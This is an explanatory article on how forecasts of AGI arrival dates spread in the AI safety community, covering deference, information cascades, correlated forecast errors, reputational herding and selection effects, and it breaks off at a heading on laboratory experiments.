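# Social pressure, deference and burnout around short AI timelines in the AI safety community

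## What AI timelines are, and who forms and spreads them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human work at least as well as people. Many of those who work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI expect it within years rather than decades. Some of them worry that people in the field may have adopted this view from a few respected forecasters instead of weighing the evidence themselves. They also ask whether colleagues who expect AGI much later are penalized for saying so, and whether expecting it so soon wears people out. The answers would not settle when AGI will come. How a forecast spreads is a separate question from how well the evidence supports it, because people can pick up a true belief from gossip or reach a false one through careful study.

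### Timelines and medians

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which AGI, or some other stated milestone, arrives. Most people give only two or three points on the distribution, or just the median, the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 90% by the end of 2060. Her median is 2033, and the remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Forecaster B has the same median. He thinks that AI systems lack one ingredient, that researchers probably won't find it until the early 2030s, and that few obstacles will remain after that.

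| AGI by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 1% |
| 2029 | 18% | 3% |
| 2033 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 90% | 99% |

Both A and B would give their timeline as "2033". Yet at the end of 2026, A thinks AGI within three years is six times as likely as B does, so she has far more reason to drop work that takes four years. (A's figure for 2029 assumes that her 40 percentage points between 2028 and 2033 are spread evenly, at eight a year.) A median fixes only one point on the curve. With a median of 2033, the chance of AGI by 2029 could be anything from zero to just under half.

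The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), makes the same complaint about real forecasts. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task was then 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord thinks a smart policymaker who saw the whole distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen. In Ord's view, that conclusion undersells the forecast but is a better summary than "4 years". Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. Because this is a different milestone from Kokotajlo's,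 some of the eight-year gap between their medians may not reflect disagreement about timing.

### What counts as short

"Short" and "long" have no fixed meaning either. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described how their meanings had shifted in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that AGI might come in ten or twenty years, so preparation should start. Their opponents saw no sign that it would come in the next thirty and thought preparation premature. In 2016, the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 was bold enough that one post took 8,500 words to justify it. By 2025, Toner found, both industry leaders and traditional sceptics expected human-level AI in three to twenty years.

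Ord's examples of short and long timelines fit her account. He cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for short timelines. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. For long timelines, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045. That is about twenty years away, which would have counted as short in the old debate.

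In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis counted timelines of up to around 15 years as "short". A usable convention for 2026 is to call a median within about ten years short and one beyond about twenty years long. Because the meanings of these terms change over time, complaints about pressure need dates. For example, a researcher who met hostility to "short" timelines in 2016 may have been defending a 10% chance by 2036, whereas hostility to "long" timelines in 2026 may be directed at someone with a median of 2045.

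The labels also imply which view is normal. In one argument on the forum LessWrong, a writer who predicted a near date objected that if others could call his view short, he could call twenty years or more long, and the two sides agreed to use numbers instead. The narrowing that Toner describes may not extend beyond the tech world. By one account, when someone asked a room of computational physicists around the time of her essay whether AI could soon do their jobs, they laughed and said not in their lifetimes.

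### The people and their channels

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, organisers and forum writers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, or to the rationalists, a community centred on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. The AI safety community is small. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of these, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar areas. The figures count staff by organisation, so they miss academics and company staff whose employers don't call the work safety, and they overcount safety staff at a few broad institutes. The true number may be much higher.

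Researchers mostly enter AI safety through fellowships, in which a senior researcher mentors juniors for some months. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows should still finish one in 2026, roughly twice the number of people who worked full-time in the field in 2025. Not all of them will stay, but a large part of the community must be new. Newcomers are likely to hear about timelines first from a mentor whose recommendation matters for their next job.

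Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety, and between 30 and 60 grantmakers worldwide decide on AI safety grants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety researchers, who don't depend on these grantmakers but work for companies whose leaders have public timelines.

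People discuss timelines on LessWrong and the EA Forum (effective altruism's equivalent), in newsletters and on X, and in shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI. Berkeley also has Lighthaven, a former hotel that The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) describes as a gated complex covering much of a city block, where rationalists regularly meet tech figures. Some members of the community share houses. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports on a Sunday picnic in a park that the organiser chose because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. A couple of dozen people from start-ups, large tech companies, research nonprofits and protest groups came to talk about slowing AI down. One guest had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay,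 and another was having doubts about a PhD. The guests were probably not representative, even of the community. But they were socialising, networking and discussing how long the world has left with the same people, so someone who fell out with the group over timelines could lose friends as well as professional contacts.

Other channels reach people who have never been to Berkeley. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, offers its students an audio reading of Toner's essay. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, had funded 30 projects to make AI safety content by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though some of the videos such groups back leave out the direst forecasts.

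### From a report to a number

In November 2026 a technical estimate became a date on a stranger's blog within days. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, drew on this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they meant that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They added that they had published in a hurry and might have made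 modelling errors, but doubted that any error would undermine the main conclusions. They also wrote in the title that the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, looks like it will happen in 2027 after all.

A day later, Wennerberg (2026), a blogger from outside the field, repeated the forecast in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* He described it as a "consensus prediction" of an AI that could match a lab employee, due "sometime in 2027". He kept the proviso about the current path but dropped the word "likely" and the warning about errors. He also changed the milestone from an AI that could replace an entire research staff to one that could match one member of it. He was writing to criticise the forecasters and had no particular obligation to repeat their caveats.

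Friendlier readers also seem to lose qualifications. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that many people were re-evaluating their timelines after METR's report, and worried that some now treated full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility. (He put the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.) He also thought much of the shift was overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace for months, and he asked why people hadn't believed it until METR said it. If he is right, part of the November shift was a response to who was speaking. But an outside evaluator's word about a company is better evidence than the company's own, so a reader who wasn't deferring to anyone would also have updated when METR reported, and the episode is consistent with both explanations.

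It doesn't show that 2027 is the right year either. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI systems manage far shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts project. He draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.

People also spread timelines in conversation, which leaves few records. One participant in the LessWrong dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits that for several years his timelines had been "very influenced by whoever I have talked with most recently". People usually remember just a year from these conversations, and Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of that in 2027, because so many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustrative scenario.

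### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

The community has terms for separating a person's own judgement from hearsay. An independent impression, or inside view, is what a person would believe from the arguments and data alone, leaving aside what others believe. An all-things-considered view also takes other people's opinions into account. According to the EA Forum's entry *independent impression*, the distinction came into regular use only around 2017, when Gregory Lewis distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". A person moves from the first kind of view to the second by deferring, which means shifting their belief toward another person's because of who holds it, without having assessed the reasons.

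Suppose Mira has studied the benchmark results and arrived at a median of 2040, but a forecaster she respects says 2030. If she works through his argument and finds it good, she can reasonably change her independent impression, and she has not deferred to him. If she has no time for that but trusts him as much as herself, she might also reasonably split the difference, keeping her independent impression at 2040 while moving her all-things-considered view to 2035.

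The trouble starts when she reports only the second number. Her colleague Tom, whose own impression is 2045, hears "2035" from Mira and "2030" from the forecaster, takes these for two separate opinions and averages all three, which gives him about 2037. He meant to give the forecaster a third of the weight. In fact he has given him half: the forecaster's own third, plus half of Mira's. Now put twenty colleagues in Mira's position instead of one. Tom means to give the forecaster one part in 22, and still gives him half. (Averaging medians is a crude way to combine forecasts, but the double counting does not depend on it.)

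Deference does not necessarily shorten timelines. In an informal LessWrong poll in 2021, respondents' inside views were notably shorter than their all-things-considered views, which also take other people's opinions into account, so deference apparently lengthened their timelines. This is weak evidence, as the man who ran the poll acknowledged.

Some members of the community advise people to choose projects based on their independent impressions, even while believing the blended view. If everyone does this, the field's work spreads over the whole range of scenarios. Otherwise, people may crowd into the single most likely scenario because their blended views are much the same.

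### Four claims

People can come to agree without much private deference like Mira's. In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. In reputational herding, people stay close to the accepted forecast because being wrong alone would hurt their reputation more than being wrong with others. A selection effect makes a group's average differ from the outside average because of who joins and who leaves, even if nobody changes their mind. These possibilities bear on four claims that critics and a fair number of members make about the community.

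The first claim is that people defer to a few forecasters. This is more likely if people name the same handful of sources, if they cannot reconstruct the arguments behind the date they give, or if their median estimates follow a forecaster's announcement that contained no new evidence. It is less likely if people reach similar dates by methods that don't share inputs, or if the estimates of outsiders with no ties to the community shift at the same time and by as much. A general shift just after a new AI model comes out doesn't help settle the question, since people could be deferring to forecasters or responding to the model themselves.

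The second claim is that the community penalises long timelines. It would be supported if people with long timelines lost jobs, grants or invitations even though their work was as good as that of people who fared better. A gap between what people say in private and in public would also support it. Evidence against it would include sceptics of short timelines who do well in the community. If people with short timelines reported penalties just as often, that would suggest that the community penalises unusual views in either direction. Fellowships that attract applicants who already think AGI is close could also tilt the field towards short timelines without anyone being penalised.

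The third claim is that urgency causes burnout, meaning lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness that come from work. The best evidence would follow the same people over time and show that burnout rose after their timelines shortened, and rose less among colleagues in similar jobs whose timelines did not shorten. A burnout rate no higher than in other insecure, competitive work would be evidence against the claim, since short grants and 3% acceptance rates can exhaust even people who expect AGI in 2060. Causation might also run the other way, if people who are already low adopt shorter timelines.

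The fourth claim is that deference, penalties and exhaustion distort the community's forecasts and its choice of research. For forecasts, errors that lean the same way as the group's opinion would support the claim if the people making them had the evidence to do better. Forecasts that scatter widely and miss in both directions would count against it. For research, the test is whether people give up more long projects than their own probabilities justify. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so he reduces the value he assigns to a book that needs five years by about a fifth. Someone with the same forecast who refuses all five-year projects has some other reason, which could be social pressure or a sound judgement that early work is more neglected and so worth more.

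## How deference, reputation and selection could distort a group's forecast

A group can settle on a bad forecast even if every member reasons well. People may follow one another's conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them, count one forecast several times, or hide their doubts to protect their careers. They may also have agreed before they met. Most of the theory comes from economists and statisticians studying investors, diners and expert panels rather than AI. But it gives quantitative results, and each mechanism should leave different traces in what people say about timelines.

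### Information cascades

In 1992 two papers independently showed how rational people can end up ignoring their own evidence. One of them, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), uses a simple model in which people answer a yes-or-no question one after another.

Suppose a group wants to know whether AGI will arrive by 2035 and initially considers yes and no equally likely. Each member has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They answer in turn, each hearing the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

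Ana goes first. Her evidence points to yes, so she says yes, and Ben can work out what she saw. If his own evidence also points to yes, he agrees. If it points to no, the two pieces cancel out, leaving him back at even odds, and he tosses a coin.

Chloe has heard two yeses, but her own evidence points to no. Her evidence cancels Ana's, so she has only Ben's answer to go on, and it is weak evidence because he may have tossed a coin. If the right answer is yes, Ben would have agreed with Ana 85% of the time (the 70% of cases in which his evidence pointed to yes, plus half of the other 30%). If the right answer is no, he would still have agreed with her 65% of the time. Chloe therefore puts the chance of yes at 85/(85 + 65), or about 57%, and says yes against her own evidence. She would also have said yes if her evidence had supported it, so Dev, who is next, learns nothing from her answer.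 He and everyone after him face the same choice she did, which is called an information cascade. Even a hundred yeses in a row would justify only about 75% confidence, the same as the first two.

If Ana and Ben disagree, their answers cancel out and Chloe starts afresh, as if she were first in the queue. So there are three possibilities after every pair:

| The pair's answers | Probability | What the next person does |
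|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.5% | Agrees, whatever her own evidence |
| Both wrong | 19.5% | Agrees, whatever her own evidence |
| One right, one wrong | 21% | Relies on her own evidence |

The 19.5% is the chance that Ana's evidence misleads her (30%) multiplied by the chance that Ben then joins her (65%). Since a split only restarts the process, the group's chance of ending up in a wrong cascade is 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. A cascade usually forms quickly, and the chance of getting through ten people without one is about 1 in 2,500.

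If 100 such people wrote down their answers in secret, the majority would be wrong about one time in 100,000. A person who relied only on her own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time. Listening to others' answers would reduce that only to 25%, while pooling the evidence would almost eliminate the error.

The other paper, Banerjee (1992), *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, has a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and general opinion favours restaurant A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private tips that B is better, but the one with a tip for A arrives first and picks A. The second diner's tip cancels the first's, so she goes by general opinion and also picks A. Everyone else then does the same, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have gone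 to B and so would the rest. Her choice is the best one for her, but it hides her tip from the diners behind her, and Banerjee calls this harm to them a "herd externality".

Stubbornness would help in the AGI example too. If Ben overrates his own evidence slightly, he never tosses the coin, and Chloe can tell exactly what he saw. The chance of a wrong cascade then falls from 25% to about 19%. This gives some support to the community's habit of asking for independent impressions. A person who reports her own reading of the evidence helps everyone who listens to her, even if some deference would have improved her own forecast.

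Respected experts can make a group's forecast less accurate. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) discusses "fashion leaders", people whom others regard as better informed. Suppose Ana speaks first, and her evidence is right 71% of the time while everyone else's is right 70% of the time. The others now copy her even when their own evidence disagrees, so the group is wrong whenever Ana is, which is 29% of the time, compared with 25% if her evidence were no better than theirs. The group gains from following her only if she is right more than about 75% of the time. A public report slightly more reliable than each person's own evidence does the same damage if it comes out before anyone has spoken. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior, which avoids the problem. Forecasters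 who publish first and have the largest audiences recreate it.

A cascade is also easy to break. Chloe is only 57% confident when she goes against her own evidence, so one new public finding as informative as a single person's evidence can make the next person reconsider. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with groups that punish dissent, where small shocks rarely have much effect and conformity tends to strengthen over time. In the AI safety community, a cascade would therefore better explain timelines that jump by years after minor news, while fear of punishment would better explain timelines that hardly move after major news. Large jumps after major news would not distinguish a cascade from people simply following the evidence.

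Cascades may not apply to timelines, because people in the model can only say yes or no, whereas a forecast can be any date or probability. Suppose Ana gives a probability of 70%, and Ben, whose evidence points the other way, says 50%. Chloe can infer both people's evidence from the two numbers, so no cascade starts. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that cascades usually disappear when answers can vary continuously, because each answer then still reflects a little of what that person knows.

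Adding a few answer options is not enough to prevent cascades, though. Suppose people can also answer "could go either way" (50%), and the penalty for an error grows with its square. Ana's 70% is nearer to 50% than to 100%, so she chooses the middle answer whichever way her evidence points. Ben learns nothing from her answer and does the same, so the group learns nothing. Cascades can also survive on a continuous scale if only an exactly right answer is rewarded, as in Banerjee's full model. A forecaster who wants credit for naming the right year may then do better to repeat someone else's forecast than to adjust it by six months.

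People in AI safety publish their reasoning, often at length, and if everyone could see all the evidence, the group would eventually reach the right answer. So the cascade model fits best where people hear only a forecast year without the reasoning behind it, or see only what others do. Leaving a PhD, for example, is a yes-or-no decision, and a student who has watched five friends leave may treat their departures as stronger evidence than they are. Experimenters have also looked for cascades in the laboratory.

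### Counting one forecast many times

Mira averaged her own view with a forecaster's. She was not in a cascade, because her number still reflected what she knew, but Tom mistook it for a separate opinion. How much this harms a group's forecast depends on how correlated its members' errors are.

Suppose fifty people study AI independently and each makes a forecast whose error has a standard deviation of ten years. If they average their forecasts, most of the errors cancel out, and the standard deviation falls to only 1.4 years. Now suppose each of the fifty first averages their own forecast with that of a well-known forecaster who is no more accurate than they are. Their individual errors shrink from ten years to about seven, because each is now averaging two independent forecasts. But half of the well-known forecaster's error is now in all fifty forecasts, and averaging can't remove it, so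 the error of the group's average grows from 1.4 years to about five.

The general rule follows from the variance of an average. If n forecasts are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, then together they are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts of the same quality. In the example, half of the variance in each blended forecast comes from the same man, so ρ is 0.5. Fifty such forecasts are worth 50/25.5, or about two. More forecasters hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ:

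| Number of forecasts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If forecasters' errors have a pairwise correlation of even 0.1, a thousand forecasters provide only about as much information as ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a more general version of the problem and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". A later article on their result is titled *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991).

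An observer can't easily detect this from the forecasts themselves, because an error that everyone shares doesn't show up in the spread. The fifty blended numbers still have a standard deviation of about five years, which looks like a healthy range of opinion. An observer who took them as independent would divide that by the square root of fifty and conclude that the average was accurate to within 0.7 years, when the true figure is five.

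For the same reason, a single outsider can add far more to the group's forecast than another insider. A fifty-first member whose forecast is equally correlated with the others adds less than a thousandth of an independent forecast. An equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to the group's adds a whole independent forecast, half as much as the fifty insiders provide together, and should get about a third of the total weight. This holds only if the outsider is as accurate as an individual insider, which people who have followed AI closely for years may reasonably dispute.

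Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when nobody copies anyone else. Two people who have never met may both rely on METR's measurements, and if those measurements are misleading, both will be wrong in the same way. Agreement alone doesn't imply correlated errors, however. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse because they can calculate it. Estimating ρ properly would require a record of past errors, which nobody has for the arrival of AGI because the record would have to cover many such arrivals. The formula therefore shows how much a shared source could matter, but the actual value of ρ for AI timelines is unknown.

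### Reputation and private doubt

Chloe believed what she said, though only barely. People may also say things they don't believe. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves, because they worry about their reputation in the labour market. This is rational for the managers even though it is bad for society.

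Their argument depends on what observers infer from disagreement. Capable people tend to notice the same things, so if two forecasters disagree, at least one of them is probably not very capable. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of being good forecasters, and neither knows which kind they are. Good forecasters all see the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time. Bad ones might as well toss a coin. Ana speaks first, then Ben, and observers take both at their word. Once the outcome is known, they work out the probability that Ben is good:

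| | Ben turns out right | Ben turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He agreed with Ana | 64% | 53% |
| He disagreed with Ana | 47% | 20% |

Ben looks better if he agrees with Ana and is wrong than if he disagrees with her and is right. When his evidence contradicts hers, he has no idea which of them is right, so he can expect observers to rate him at about 58% if he agrees with her and 33% if he says what he thinks. Observers may realise that he would have agreed whatever he saw, and give him no credit for it, but his rating then only returns to 50%, which is still better than 33%.

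With AGI forecasts, employers and grantmakers have to judge people years before anyone knows who was right, so a forecast that proves correct in 2040 can't help someone applying for a job in 2026. If evaluators go only by agreement, they will rate Ben at 60% when he agrees with Ana and 33% when he doesn't.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that reputational herding generally does not require good forecasters to make similar errors, contrary to what Scharfstein and Stein thought. Suppose everyone starts out 60% confident that AGI will come by 2035, and good forecasters' errors are independent. If Ana says yes and Ben's evidence points to no, the two cancel and he is back at 60%. He wants to turn out right, so he says yes, and his own evidence never reaches anyone else. Ottaviani and Sørensen also point out that concern for reputation can reduce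 herding, because under some conditions someone with his own money at stake would follow the crowd and someone protecting his reputation would not.

These results depend on how observers give credit. In a community that especially admires people who were right before everyone else, an ambitious newcomer may gain more from an unusual forecast than from a safe one, and may exaggerate her disagreement. Determining which incentive is stronger in AI safety would require evidence about hiring and funding.

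People may keep quiet about their doubts to protect their careers, avoid hostility or keep their friends. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from your private one because honesty would hurt you socially. He was mainly interested in politics, but the same thing can happen with beliefs. Imagine a group of 100 in which sixty people privately doubt that AGI is close. Each would say so if enough others did. The boldest needs one other open doubter, the next needs two, the next three, and so on up to sixty. Nobody goes first, so a visitor would think the whole group agreed that AGI is close. Then a newcomer openly doubts it. The boldest doubter joins her, the two of them are enough for the next person to join, and this continues until all sixty have spoken. But if the third-boldest had needed four others instead of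 three, only the newcomer and the two boldest would have spoken, and the visitor would have thought that the doubters were a small fringe.

Anonymous surveys can help distinguish hidden doubt from a cascade. Someone who hides her doubts should give a later date in an anonymous survey than she does in public. Chloe would give the same answer in both, because Ana and Ben have persuaded her by the time she speaks. To detect the cascade, a survey would have to ask her what her own evidence suggested, apart from what she had heard from them.

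### Who joins

A community can have unusual timelines without any copying, confusion or fear, simply because of who joins. Suppose that each person outside AI safety has a median estimate of the time until AGI. Half of these estimates are below 25 years, and their natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 11 and 56 years. If only people with estimates below 15 years find the problem urgent enough to change careers, about 26% of the population qualify, and the median estimate among those who join is about ten years.

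The community's typical timeline is therefore 15 years shorter than the public's, even though nobody changed their mind. The result doesn't depend much on the exact cut-off. If everyone with a median below 25 years joined, the typical member would still expect AGI in about 15 years.

The order of events would show whether selection is at work. If newcomers already had short timelines when they applied, and kept them, selection explains the gap between the community's timelines and everyone else's. If they arrived with timelines like everyone else's and shortened them within a few months of joining, something in the community changed their minds, whether argument or deference. A single survey of current members can't distinguish these cases. Selection and deference can also happen together. A newcomer with a median of 14 years may join a group that selection has formed around a median of ten,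 take its members for experts who reached that figure by study, and shorten her own timeline out of respect for them.

This makes it hard to know how much to trust the people who have studied a question most. Outsiders' views can deserve weight even if they haven't engaged with the arguments. One writer on the EA Forum observes that Sikh scholars know the arguments for Sikhism better than anyone, yet most people don't treat that as a reason to convert. He suggests that an outsider should move towards a group's unusual view if its members started out with ordinary views and changed them after doing research, but should give it less weight than their expertise would suggest if they held it from the start. That history is often hard to reconstruct, and people who have followed the community for long enough to know it have usually gone through the same selection.

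### Which way the error would run

None of these models can show that the community's timelines are too short. Swapping yes and no in the cascade example leaves the chance of a wrong cascade at 25%, and a group is as likely to get stuck on "AGI is far off" as on "AGI is near". The formula for correlated forecasts gives the likely size of the group's error but not its direction. Reputation pulls people towards whatever forecast prevails where they work. That is usually a short one in the AI safety community of 2026, but it would have been a long one in a university department in 2016 where people found the subject embarrassing. Kokotajlo thinks cascades have made timelines longer.

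The selection example produces short timelines by construction, but the resulting gap between the community and the public does not show which of them is wrong. If AGI arrives in ten years, the people who joined will have judged well, and the public's median of 25 years will have been too long. Evidence that a belief spread socially is not enough to conclude that it puts AGI too early. That conclusion requires a separate reason, based on evidence about AI, to think that the first people to speak or the people who joined erred in that direction.

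### The case for deferring

Nobody can do without deference, despite these risks. A person who wants an independent opinion on AGI needs to know something about machine learning, the economics of computing, chip supply and the history of past forecasts. She also has to decide whether to get vaccinated and whom to vote for. She could become an expert on a few such questions, but not on all of them. When forecasters who work on timelines full-time know more than she does, moving towards their views will usually make her more accurate, as it did for the fifty people in the earlier example.

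Clever people can produce convincing arguments for false conclusions, so someone who has been misled before may sensibly stay with conventional opinion even when he can't refute the argument against it. A commenter on LessWrong compares him to Charlie Brown, who shouldn't try to kick the football even if he has a formal proof that Lucy won't pull it away this time. However, this caution favours deferring to society at large rather than to AI safety researchers, which would give most people longer timelines.

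Owen Cotton-Barratt, a writer on effective altruism, distinguishes two kinds of deference. In epistemic deference, a person adopts someone else's view because she thinks he is in a better position to know. In deference to authority, she goes along with his view because she is formally or socially expected to, as an employee does with a manager. Both are useful. Large projects would be impossible if everyone had to agree with every decision before acting on it.

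Following a plan and adopting the belief behind it cause trouble when people confuse them. Suppose a research organisation plans on the assumption that AGI will arrive by 2030. An employee can work to that plan while thinking that 2045 is more likely. If neither she nor her manager makes this clear, she may come to believe the assumption and repeat it as her own opinion. Cotton-Barratt also thinks that effective altruists, who admire independent thinking, are too reluctant to ask for plain obedience. If leaders can't say "please do this even if you disagree", they may pressure people to agree instead. Pressure over timelines might therefore arise without anyone setting out to punish dissent. He suggests that people do the work and tell the manager that they would have done something else.

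A commenter on his essay saw less of a problem, arguing that effective altruism handles deference fairly well because junior people defer to senior ones, while senior people gain status by differing from one another. If people adopt opinions only from those senior to them, few opinions return to their source looking like new evidence. That would prevent some double counting, but it would not help Tom, who hears the same senior forecaster's view from twenty juniors. Newcomers also make up a large part of the AI safety community, so most opinions about timelines may be adopted from someone else.

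Another objection concerns what people should do once they have deferred. Suppose you think a new project has a 90% chance of success and would be worth $1,000 if it worked, while experts give it a 10% chance and a value of $100. If you trust both views equally and average the probabilities and the values separately, the project is worth 50% of $550, or $275. But if you calculate its worth on each view first, you get $900 and $10, which average to $455. The commenter who gave this example concluded that blended probabilities are a poor guide to action, since an unusual plan often matters most in the worlds where it works. The reply was that ordinary probability can handle this. If you find the corner of something buried that may be a boulder or a treasure chest, you multiply the chance that it is treasure by the chance of digging it out and by its value. The reply seems right, and the lesson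 for timelines is to keep track of whole scenarios. Someone who defers on the date of AGI should also ask what her project would be worth if AGI came on that date.

### Deferring openly

TsviBT, a LessWrong writer who has worked on AI alignment, is the community's most persistent critic of deference. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), he accepts that people often have good reason to defer, but lists several problems with it. People who borrow an opinion don't get the details that produced it, so they can't update it properly when new evidence arrives. For instance, someone who holds a median of 2030 because a forecaster does can't tell whether a disappointing new model should push it back by one year or five. He also argues that deference weakens the motive to learn, because people who will defer anyway have little reason to gather information. People may copy a belief that nobody holds, if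 they infer it from a leader's behaviour or mistake a public relations line for his real view. Deference also reinforces itself when people choose whom to follow by looking at who already has followers.

His readers disagreed about how far this goes. One preferred to speak of "delegating" beliefs and thought it brought large gains in efficiency, and probably in accuracy, as long as people delegated to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. Another thought it depended on one's job, and that researchers who want to make discoveries should be wary of deferring on their own subject, though they can still take a trusted colleague's confidence as a sign of what is worth investigating. That seems sensible, and on this view a grantmaker or a biosecurity specialist who borrows someone's AGI timeline has done nothing wrong.

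TsviBT returned to the subject in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), where he admits to having deferred himself. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he would explain how it might help to control an AI's values. This was true, but he now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky was, and that it seemed interesting and he knew some maths. TsviBT thinks Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned about AI for over twenty years, was the best strategic thinker on AI. Even so, he thinks that deference to Yudkowsky led the community to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI.

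He makes the same complaint about timelines. He writes that most of the resources for reducing existential risk from AI rest on a presumption that AGI will come in less than a decade, and he considers this consensus somewhat overconfident and "somewhat unreal". He would like people to say, when it is true, that they expect AGI soon mainly because Alice and Bob do. He could then criticise what Alice and Bob have written instead of a general mood that nobody in particular has to defend. This is one observer's impression, and he gives no figures for how many people hold the view second-hand.

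Wei Dai, another long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected to the example. He listed several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements that had looked like mistakes to him at the time, including the hope that a small team could win a race to build safe AI. He argued that people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied these questions themselves and had no need to defer on them. TsviBT answered that each question was at least a career's work, especially for someone just starting out. He added that his point was that deference had gone badly even when people deferred to the best person available. The two were partly talking past each other, as Dai later acknowledged, but part of their disagreement is real and bears on timelines. Better ways to judge forecasters would help if people are choosing the wrong experts, but even a perfect choice would leave the group's errors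 correlated if too many people follow the same expert.

In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, published shortly afterwards, TsviBT proposes remedies, most of which involve saying where an opinion comes from. TsviBT recommends that people name the person they are relying on, let critics argue with that person, and say what would make them stop trusting that person. People who adjust a probability in light of others' opinions should also give the figure they had before, which is the number Tom needed from Mira. If the fifty people who split the difference with a forecaster also reported their original figures, they could keep their individual gains in accuracy, and anyone who wanted the group's view could average those figures and bring the error back to about 1.4 years.

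Admitting deference is socially difficult because the community expects people either to defend their beliefs or to change their minds, and someone who is deferring can do neither very well. He can pretend to have worked it out for himself, or he can admit that he hasn't and look less serious than his colleagues. TsviBT wants people to treat "I'm going by what Carol says" as a respectable answer. One reader worried that this could weaken the healthy habit of offering the best argument one can find and seeing whether it holds up. TsviBT agreed, and suggested that people give both the argument and the real reason for their belief.

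It may be hard to get anyone to do this. TsviBT admits that he uses his own tools only a little. He has mentored many newcomers to the field, and he says they went around workshops asking established experts, including him, what was important and what they should work on. He tried to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to", and why that mattered, but says he never worked out how to do it.

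## Experiments on social influence, and herding among other forecasters

Economists and psychologists have tested several of these mechanisms on students, internet volunteers and stock analysts. The results show how readily people follow one another and whether their estimates get worse when they do.

### Cascades in the laboratory

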